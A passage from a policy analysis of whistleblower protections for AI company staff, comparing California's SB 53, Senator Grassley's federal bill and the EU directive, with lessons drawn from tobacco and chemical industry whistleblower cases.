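Grassley's bill might not protect her even on Monday. She would have to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger, but her manager is hearing about it for the first time. The bill's wording allows the company to argue that it had not yet had a chance to respond, though a court might reject that argument because accepting it would discourage people from telling their managers first.

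In Britain, having told her manager would help her justify going to outsiders, but a tribunal would still ask whether each disclosure was reasonable. Under the EU directive, if she suspected a breach, talking to the evaluator would probably not count as a report. Talking to the journalist might count if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent. Otherwise, she would have to go to an authority first.

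If she lost protection for Wednesday, her claim about Monday would also be weaker. The company would say it dismissed her for sharing secrets with outsiders, and could support this by showing that it had dismissed others for the same thing. Under SB 53 or Grassley's bill, she would have been safer telling a federal regulator on Wednesday. But an evaluator that already has access to the model might be able to test it before the release, while a regulator might not.

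Purdy did not face this choice, because the EPA was the relevant authority and employed scientists who understood chemicals. Outsiders do much of the serious testing of AI models, according to Sayidali and colleagues. But developers' staff may worry about talking to them, since Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

### Whether SB 53 covers too few people and dangers

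Before passing SB 53, the legislature removed contractors from its protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. LawAI objects that developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. It also warns that it is unclear exactly which employees are "covered". A court might include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.

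The law's defenders can reply that people whose job is to assess these risks will make better-informed reports. Every employee can also report a violation, and SB 53 turned many safety failures into violations by requiring developers to publish safety plans and follow them. LawAI considers this the law's major success. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits the law with making companies tell staff about their rights.

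The older cases mostly support the critics. Purdy assessed risks to wildlife, so a similar definition would have covered him. Kris Hansen measured chemicals and was told not to ask what her results meant, so it is less certain that she would have been covered. Glenn Evers designed food coatings and probably would not have qualified. Two senators cited by Gitau and colleagues said the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover those employees.

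SB 53's threshold for harm would also have excluded most of the dangers that tobacco and chemical insiders knew about. Cigarettes and PFAS harm people gradually, through many separate exposures, so even thousands of deaths would not count as a "single incident". LawAI raises the same problem for an AI model that causes hundreds of deaths at different times. SB 53 also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however much damage they do.

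The threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophe could happen. But someone who had warned OpenAI about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face breach would still have had to connect that weakness to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. New York's test would have been much easier to meet.

### What the federal bill leaves out

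Supporters of Grassley's bill prefer the "substantial and specific danger" test because many AI risks are not illegal. Federal employees have had protection under this test for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Under that approach, an engineer with worrying test results for a particular model would have a much better case than one who feared some future model might escape.

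Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but identify three gaps. First, it does little for someone who is still deciding whether to speak. It would stop a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against a protected report, but the company could still ask people to sign one that might frighten them out of reporting. They want Congress to ban such agreements, as the SEC does for reports to it. DeNoble's experience supports their view, because Philip Morris made him withdraw his paper with only two letters. SB 53 already bans such agreements for the employees it covers.

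The second gap is in protection for outside testers. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. If a METR researcher reported an AI developer to Congress, the bill would protect the researcher from METR but not from the developer, which could cut off access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer gives access under a written agreement. Sayidali and colleagues also worry about unpaid researchers who test models without an invitation.

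The third is company shares. Gitau and colleagues put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. For an engineer who received half her pay in equity and was out of work for a year after being dismissed, double back pay would be about $1.1 million if a court counted the equity. If it did not, she would receive about $557,000, which would only replace the salary and equity she had lost. The bill also does not specify whether cancelling vested shares counts as retaliation, the threat Daniel Kokotajlo faced.

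Gitau and colleagues describe another pressure, one that hardly features in the tobacco and chemical cases. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. The proposed remedy would let them stay and work while their complaint is pending. Help has to come early, because damages won years later would not have replaced the medical cover that Jeffrey Wigand's family needed.

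They also propose presuming retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, as California already does. The company could still prove it had another reason. The presumption would have helped Ryan Beiermeister, whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objections, but only if the law protected those objections.

### Trade secrets, security and vague standards

OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* supports the federal bill but acknowledges that companies have real secrets to protect. The bill limits the risk to those secrets by protecting reports to managers and officials but not to the press. The older cases give reason to distrust a company's own account of what must stay secret. In Minnesota, tobacco companies withdrew many of their claims of privilege once a court official asked them to defend those claims for documents he had picked.

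Security is a stronger objection, because Grassley's bill protects reports to any member of Congress. If a member described in a speech how to disable a model's safeguards, as Henry Waxman described Philip Morris's nicotine research, the speech could help attackers. Congress could reduce this danger by sending the most sensitive technical details to an agency or committee equipped to protect them.

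Gitau and colleagues would also protect disclosures to the public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Federal employees already have some protection for direct public disclosure, although Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in the United States. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that his agency was cutting marshals from overnight flights despite a hijacking warning. The agency fired him, but the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015 because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure, only the agency's regulations. Congress could similarly protect public warnings about AI and list in the statute the secrets that nobody may publish.

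The complaint about vague standards applies more to "failure to appropriately respond" than to "substantial and specific danger", which judges have interpreted many times. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the first phrase because a company could call almost any response appropriate. Companies also have reason to dislike it, because they cannot know in advance which response would satisfy a court.

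The law firm Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, warns in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* that companies would need to keep better records and might have to rewrite their nondisclosure agreements. These changes seem manageable, because the nuclear industry has had a similar test of causation since 1992 without an overwhelming number of complaints.

A more serious problem is that OSHA's investigators would apply the standard. They would have to judge whether an engineer had good reason to think a model was dangerous, though not whether it was. They already miss most of their deadlines, and few are likely to know much about AI. The engineer could at least go to federal court after 180 days.
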